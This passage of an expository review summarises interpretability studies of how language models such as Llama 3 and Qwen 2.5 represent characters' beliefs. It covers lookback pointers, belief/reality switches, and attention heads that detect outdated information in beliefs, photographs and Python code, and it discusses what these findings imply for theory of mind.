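| 34 to 52 | beer |
| After 56 | tea |

Neither run had produced "beer". If the copied list had contained the word "tea", the answer would have been "tea", as it was after layer 56, and if it had contained nothing relevant, the answer would have stayed "coffee". The answer in the second story is the first drink mentioned, and the first drink in the original story is beer. So in layers 34 to 52 the colon must hold something equivalent to "the first drink". Prakash and colleagues found this effect consistently across 80 pairs of stories.

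Another experiment tested whether the pointer and the address come from the same labels. When the researchers swapped the two characters' labels and the two objects' labels, the model's answer stayed the same, as expected, because the pointer and the address had both changed and still matched. When the researchers also kept the lists at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink.

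The stories can also include sentences about who can see whom, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob then knows that the cup contains coffee. Without that sentence, the right answer would be "unknown". Prakash and colleagues think the model creates a label for this relation and uses it in a further lookback. They patched activations from stories in which one character could see the other into stories in which that character couldn't. Patching the sentence about visibility worked only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In between, neither worked alone, but patching both did. We would expect this if the model matches the pointer to the address in those layers, since a new pointer doesn't fit an old address. They suspect that this lookback fetches the order label of the character being watched, but their evidence for that is indirect.

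No character in the restaurant story holds a false belief. Bob either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, so a model can answer without separating his beliefs from the facts. The prompt also states the rule for updating beliefs. Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, which includes Noor's story and others where characters hold false beliefs. They found the same kind of pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the fetched word after layer 59. But the labels occupied different parts of the residual stream than in the restaurant story, and the researchers call the BigToM evidence preliminary.

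The account also covers only successes, because the 80 pairs came from questions the model had answered correctly. Llama 3 70B was right more than 90% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B also did well and gave similar patching results. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was right 72% of the time when the stories had no sentences about visibility and 31% when they did. When the stories had three characters, none of the three large models could reliably handle visibility. Patching hasn't shown what goes wrong in these cases.

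### One slot and a switch

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses sentences in which belief and fact conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model has to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

They patched only a small part of the list of numbers at a time. If $h$ is the list in the run they want to change and $h'$ the list from another run, the new list is

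$$h_{\text{new}} = P h' + (I - P)h$$

where $P$ picks out a few directions and $I - P$ leaves everything else alone. A search finds the $P$ that best carries the intended change, without altering the model itself.

Steele and colleagues began with the words for the colours. A part of the list that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality, and vice versa. On a scale where 0% is the effect of a random part and 100% is the part's control over its own kind of answer, its control over the other kind averaged 95% in Qwen 2.5 14B, 89% in Mistral 7B and 87% in OLMo 2 7B. They call this part a value slot. It holds a colour but doesn't determine whether the model uses that colour as a belief or as a fact.

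The model selects between the real colour and Anna's belief at the end of the question. If the prompt is "The cup is", models usually give the real colour, red, even though Anna believes the cup is blue. The researchers took a small part of the final token's list from a text about somebody's belief that a different object was, say, green, and copied it to the end of "The cup is". The answer always became blue, not green, so the copied part switched the model to Anna's belief without carrying over a colour. A similar part switched questions about belief back to reality. The two switches are largely separate, since using one in place of the other had at most 16% of the normal effect in the three main models.

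A search like this can find directions that change an answer when researchers insert them but play no role in ordinary runs. Steele and colleagues therefore removed each switch from otherwise unaltered runs. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on belief fell from 96% to 0%, and accuracy on reality fell from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size barely changed accuracy, so the model appears to use these switches.

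The slot that controls the answer doesn't distinguish belief from fact, but Qwen 2.5 7B still encodes the difference at the colour words. A probe on those words identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about belief or the sentence about reality.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer. For example, if Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, then Carol should think the cup is blue. In base models, the part of the list that controlled stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and vice versa, with transfer between 74% and 97%. Transfer was less symmetrical in instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, at 89% from inferred to stated beliefs but only 47% from stated to inferred.

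Models seem to represent stated and inferred beliefs in much the same place but compute them differently. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the inferred belief changed in about 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about who saw what left a stated belief unchanged in at least 95% of cases. Inferring a belief evidently requires an extra step that depends on what the character saw. This step may be the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues describe.

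Carol's task was too hard for three models with about 3 billion parameters, while three with 7 billion solved it. Only Qwen was tested at both sizes, so the other differences could be partly due to model family rather than size. Qwen 2.5 3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether the painter Carol saw came first or last. With four worked examples in the prompt, it reached 87% in either order, so part of its difficulty was applying an ability it already had. The same examples didn't help it distinguish Anna's belief from reality.

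The boundary between 3 and 7 billion parameters also depends on the task. Llama 3.1 8B is above it but failed most of the restaurant questions about visibility.

Steele and colleagues report early results on nested beliefs, meaning what one person thinks another believes. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a nested belief goes into the same slot as an ordinary belief, with transfers of 90% and 100%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, a separate switch selects the nested belief. Each result comes from only one model.

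### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

To find out how far models handle outdated beliefs with general machinery, Sahin and colleagues compared three kinds of problem, mainly in the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B:

| Problem | Outdated version | Up-to-date version |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off before it moves to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches it move. |
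| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before it moves. | Someone photographs it afterwards. |
| Python | `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of list `a`, and then an item in `a` changes. | `b = a` makes `b` another name for the same list, so `b` changes too. |

The questions are where Alice would look for the truck, where the photograph shows it, and what the item in `b` is.

Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers of 40 heads, 1,920 in all. For each head, the researchers copied its output at the last token from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer moved. With $L$ as the log-odds of the alternative answer over the original one, a head's score is

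$$s = L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{unpatched}}$$

Whether a character's belief is outdated and where she will look usually change together, so researchers chose pairs of prompts that change only one of them. In one pair, for example, Alice misses an object's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in the first story, and watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue in the second. She will look on Elm Avenue both times, but her belief is outdated only in the first story. The attention heads that mattered for this difference were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Other pairs changed only the right answer, keeping the belief either outdated or up to date in both stories. The attention heads that mattered for those pairs were mostly in layers 36 to 46.

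When both things changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler cases (correlation 0.98). Sahin and colleagues conclude that earlier heads detect a mismatch between a representation and the world, and later heads retrieve the answer. Gemma 2 27B showed the same order and a similar correlation.

Much the same attention heads detected the mismatch in all three kinds of problem. The correlation between their scores was 0.90 for beliefs and Python, 0.85 for photographs and Python, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. Beliefs correlated more strongly with code than with photographs, which is evidence against the idea that the model handles beliefs through something it learned from Sally-Anne stories. But only 49 of the 1,920 heads had a significant effect for beliefs and 19 for photographs, so a few dozen heads probably account for most of each correlation.

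Steering is a more direct test. The researchers calculated the average difference in the output of 22 mismatch heads between outdated and up-to-date cases. They did this separately for each kind of problem, then added the differences to the same heads while the model answered questions about beliefs. Compared with random directions of the same size, the shift towards the alternative answer was:

| Source of the direction | Shift in log-odds |
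|---|---|
| Photographs | 23.2 |
| Beliefs | 20.9 |
| Python | 15.6 |

A shift of 20.9 multiplies the odds of the alternative answer by about a billion. Reversing the direction moved the answer the other way.

The mechanism is less general in other respects. On photograph questions, the direction from belief questions had 68% of the effect of the direction from photograph questions, and the direction from Python questions had 23%. On Python questions, the directions from belief and photograph questions had 36% and 39% of the effect of the Python direction. The model evidently uses part of the same mechanism for all three kinds of problem, but the signals aren't identical.

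Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the mismatch signal directs the later heads to the right place in the text. They took the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories just before those heads and added or subtracted four times that amount. The heads' attention switched from one location to the other, as predicted, but most answers didn't. Only 31.1% of the true-belief answers switched to the old location, and 5.3% of the false-belief answers to the new one. Directing attention is probably only one of the ways the signal affects the answer.

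In the belief and photograph stories, the outdated answer is always the first place mentioned, so the heads could have been responding to its position. The researchers checked this with the Python problems, matching a copy and an alias so that the token supplying the answer was at the same position in both prompts. Patching the mismatch heads still changed the model's preference by roughly as much as before.

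### The contrast with the brain

In the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction, an area above the ear towards the back of the brain, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to matching stories about outdated photographs. Its activity also varies with what a person believes, but not with whether the belief is true. By contrast, the heads that Sahin and colleagues found respond to whether a representation is outdated, with little difference between representations in a mind, a photograph or a computer program. However, some researchers dispute how specialised the brain area is, and Sahin and colleagues haven't ruled out that the model has other heads specific to belief.

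Paintings, dreams and the past give a similar result. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied models with about 3 billion parameters and sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found a switch for one kind of context and tried it on the others. They measured its transfer as

$$T = \frac{\text{effect on other contexts} - \text{random effect}}{\text{effect on its own context} - \text{random effect}}$$

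and found averages of 0.73 in Qwen 2.5, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon 3. Belief didn't stand apart from the other contexts. The sentences state every colour outright, which may be why such small models could do the task when they struggled to infer what Carol thought.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report what looks like a more specialised mechanism. Their AI system, also called Mechanist, designs and runs its own experiments on language models. It tested Pythia 1B with false beliefs about general knowledge, such as James believing that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head in an early layer reduced accuracy on what the character believes from 86% to 34%, but accuracy on the facts only from 78% to 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts to 21% and raised accuracy on the character's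 belief to 100%.

These heads separate another person's stated belief from the facts, much like the switches for Anna's cup. The experiment had no paintings or photographs for comparison, so it is unclear whether the heads are specific to belief. As with KaBLE, a model could also answer correctly about James by repeating what the prompt states, so the head that mattered for his belief may just be copying.

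### How the three accounts fit together

The three groups varied different things, so they probably found different parts of the same process. Prakash and colleagues changed the order of the characters and drinks, and found how a model locates a fact. Steele and colleagues kept the story the same but asked about either belief or reality, and found a switch at the question. Sahin and colleagues mostly asked the same question about Alice but changed whether she saw the truck move, and found heads that register whether her information is out of date.

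A combined account of the food truck example would start with the model attaching labels to Alice, the truck and each location as it reads. The question about Alice then makes the model use her view rather than reality. Middle layers determine whether she missed the move, which favours the old location if she did and the new one if she didn't. Later attention heads match a pointer to an address and retrieve the street name.

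Sahin and colleagues propose that their mismatch signal chooses between the old and the current value, and that a lookback fetches the chosen one. Steele and colleagues suggest that their switch may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but say that confirming this would require intervening on the attention heads' queries and keys. All three groups studied some version of Qwen 2.5 14B, so it should be possible to trace a single story through every step in one model.

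Sahin and colleagues can push answers towards the old or the new location by adding or subtracting the same direction, while Steele and colleagues find two nearly independent switches for belief and reality. These findings don't yet fit together neatly. Both could be right, since a question about Alice's belief is still about her belief when she knows the new location, but neither study tested the other's signal.

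### Whether general machinery counts against theory of mind

If the same attention heads process both Alice's belief and an outdated photograph, their success with Alice is weak evidence that the model understands minds in particular. A model could reliably detect outdated information without representing Alice as someone who wants tacos and will drive to where she thinks they are.

Theory of mind is an ability, and its definition doesn't require a separate mechanism. People also use general memory and attention to follow who knows what. If a model reliably attributed the right beliefs to the right people and predicted what they would do, it would be odd to deny that it has theory of mind because some of the same attention heads also help it process Python code. Its use of general mechanisms would matter more if it had no others and they weren't enough for the whole task.

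The present experiments hardly test whether models can track different beliefs for different characters. Alice's stories have one relevant belief and two possible answers, so a signal meaning "outdated" is enough. If Bob had left at a different time from Alice, the model would need a separate signal for each of them and a way to link each signal to the right person. The order labels in the restaurant story could provide that link, but the large models' trouble with three characters suggests that this doesn't work reliably. There is also little evidence that a model's internal representation of a character's belief affects its predictions of what the character will do. The main sign is the ten-point gain in predicting mistaken characters' actions that came from the direction Zhu and colleagues found.

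Most of the stories also state what each character sees, so the model doesn't have to infer it. For example, they state that Noor "does not see" the swap, that Bob "can observe" Carla, or that Carol sees one painter and not the other. Models often fail at this inference when researchers alter false-belief stories to require it, for example by making a bag transparent. The experiments have revealed much more about how a model uses information about who saw what than about how it infers that information.

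These studies also cover only immediate answers, and only open models, since outside researchers can't patch closed commercial ones. Steele and colleagues worked mostly with short sentences about colours, and Sahin and colleagues with three story templates. Sahin and colleagues suggest intervening on the same heads while a model reads the more varied stories in ExploreToM. If the answers still changed as predicted, the mechanism would not be limited to one simple plot.
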